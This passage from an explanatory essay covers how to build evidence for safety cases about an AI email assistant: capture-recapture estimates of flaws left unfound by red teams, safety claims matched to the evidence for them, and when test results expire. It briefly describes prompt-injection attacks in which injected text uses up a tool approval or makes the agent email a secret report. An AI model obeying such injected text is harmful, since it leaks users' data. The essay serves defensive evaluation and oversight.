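A more serious problem is that the formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the assistant has 15 easy flaws, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team would find 16 flaws, ten of which the other team would also find. The formula would put the total at about 26, although there are 55. The overlap is large because both teams found most of the easy flaws, so it doesn't show that the search is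 nearly complete.

Shared methods have the same effect. If both teams use the same attack software, they will find many of the same flaws and miss any that the software can't find. Early estimates of the size of the web had this problem. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that researchers in 1998 compared the pages that six search engines had found, and recognised that their estimate was a minimum because the engines tended to find the same pages. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find gave a figure about 2.5 times as high. If the teams instead divide up the work, with one studying attachments and the other studying web links, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate of the number of flaws will be too high.

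Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of mistakes. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used reviews of eight documents by NASA professionals. With fewer than four reviewers, none of the six estimation methods was accurate enough, and most estimates were too low. With four or five reviewers, methods that allowed for some mistakes being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that capture-recapture tends to underestimate, and proposed a correction based on past experience. Two red teams are therefore too few for a reliable estimate, and their result is best treated as a minimum.

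Defenders may also repair flaws during a live exercise, so the second team faces a different set. And the teams have to agree on what counts as one flaw.

Even an accurate count of flaws is a poor measure of risk, because one flaw that every attacker tries matters more than ten that hardly anyone could find. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates the chance that the next report will concern a flaw nobody has seen. The estimate is the number of flaws reported exactly once divided by the total number of reports. If a bug bounty receives 200 reports and six flaws appear only once, the estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

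They call this an upper limit, but it is one only on average. In one of their simulations, with 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure 53% of the time. The estimate also assumes that future reports arise in the same way as past ones. That is reasonable for ordinary users who find a fault by accident, but attackers look for flaws the company hasn't repaired.

### Which evidence supports which claim

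*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three arguments that a system won't do something harmful: it lacks the ability, the safeguards would stop it, or it would reliably choose not to. A control evaluation can support the safeguards argument when the developer is worried about the AI system itself.

For prompt injection, an argument from inability can be very strong if it rests on the agent's permissions. An agent with no means of sending data outside the company can't email a stolen file, however an attacker words the request. But the argument also depends on how each permission is defined. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses formal proofs to examine simplified defences. If a user approves one use of the email tool, an injected instruction can use up that approval before the agent sends the intended reply. The proof shows that this attack fails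 if the user approves the exact message instead.

A proof covers only the situation and the definition of security that its designers chose. In one example from the same paper, the user's task already involves posting a secret report on a public page, and an injection makes the agent email the report instead. Under the paper's definition, this is secure because the injection reveals only what the task would have revealed anyway. The company might still consider it a breach if the email went to a competitor.

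| Claim about the email assistant | Suitable evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks no longer work | A benchmark or replay of those attacks | Someone writes a new one |
| Accidental leaks happen in fewer than 1% of tasks | Several hundred independent tasks that resemble real use | Staff start using it for other work |
| A particular kind of attack is possible | One attack that others can reproduce | Nothing, until the system changes |
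| A skilled attacker is unlikely to succeed within a week | Several separate week-long campaigns, with *q*₁ and *q*₀ measured or cautiously estimated | The teams share a blind spot, or a real attacker spends a month |
| Few flaws remain | Overlap between the findings of at least four independent teams | All the teams miss the hardest flaws |
| Injected text can't make the agent send files outside the company | Permission checks, code review or a formal proof | An engineer connects a new tool |
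| Staff can contain an attack within ten minutes | Live exercises with the staff who will be on duty | The attack comes at night or causes no alert |

A company can combine these kinds of evidence, but it can't simply add up the bits, because a benchmark and a live campaign that use the same trick partly measure the same thing. Kaur leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence, and is unsure whether the approach would work for real safety cases, which also rely on expert judgement.

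### When a result expires

A test result describes the system and the attackers on the day of the test. Aircraft software stays the same after certification until someone approves a change. AI systems change more often, and Lee and colleagues point out that a model's provider may update it without the knowledge of the company using it. Any new model, tool, filter or set of instructions can make earlier evidence outdated.

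Evidence can also become outdated when the system hasn't changed, because attackers may share a new technique or get a better model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, but its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. A company that had tested a similar network only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have had good reason to conclude that the network was safe from AI attackers, but that conclusion would soon have been false.

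Clymer's team therefore recommends that red-teaming continue after release. The red-teamers may spend months looking for attacks, search the internet for new ones and buy them on illegal markets, as real attackers might. If the estimated risk is about to pass the limit, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Someone other than the developer also needs to check that the evidence is still current. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders do this, and that a registry keep each approved version of a safety case so that oversight organisations can trace changes. Requirements for outside audits are growing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a state law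 that requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

The email company could write rules into its safety case for when evidence expires. It might rerun the benchmark after every update, and hold new live campaigns every three months and whenever the model or its permissions change. If someone publishes an attack that works on the assistant, earlier campaigns in which no attack succeeded no longer support the claim. The company would then have to switch off the affected features until it had repaired the flaw and new attackers had tested the repair.
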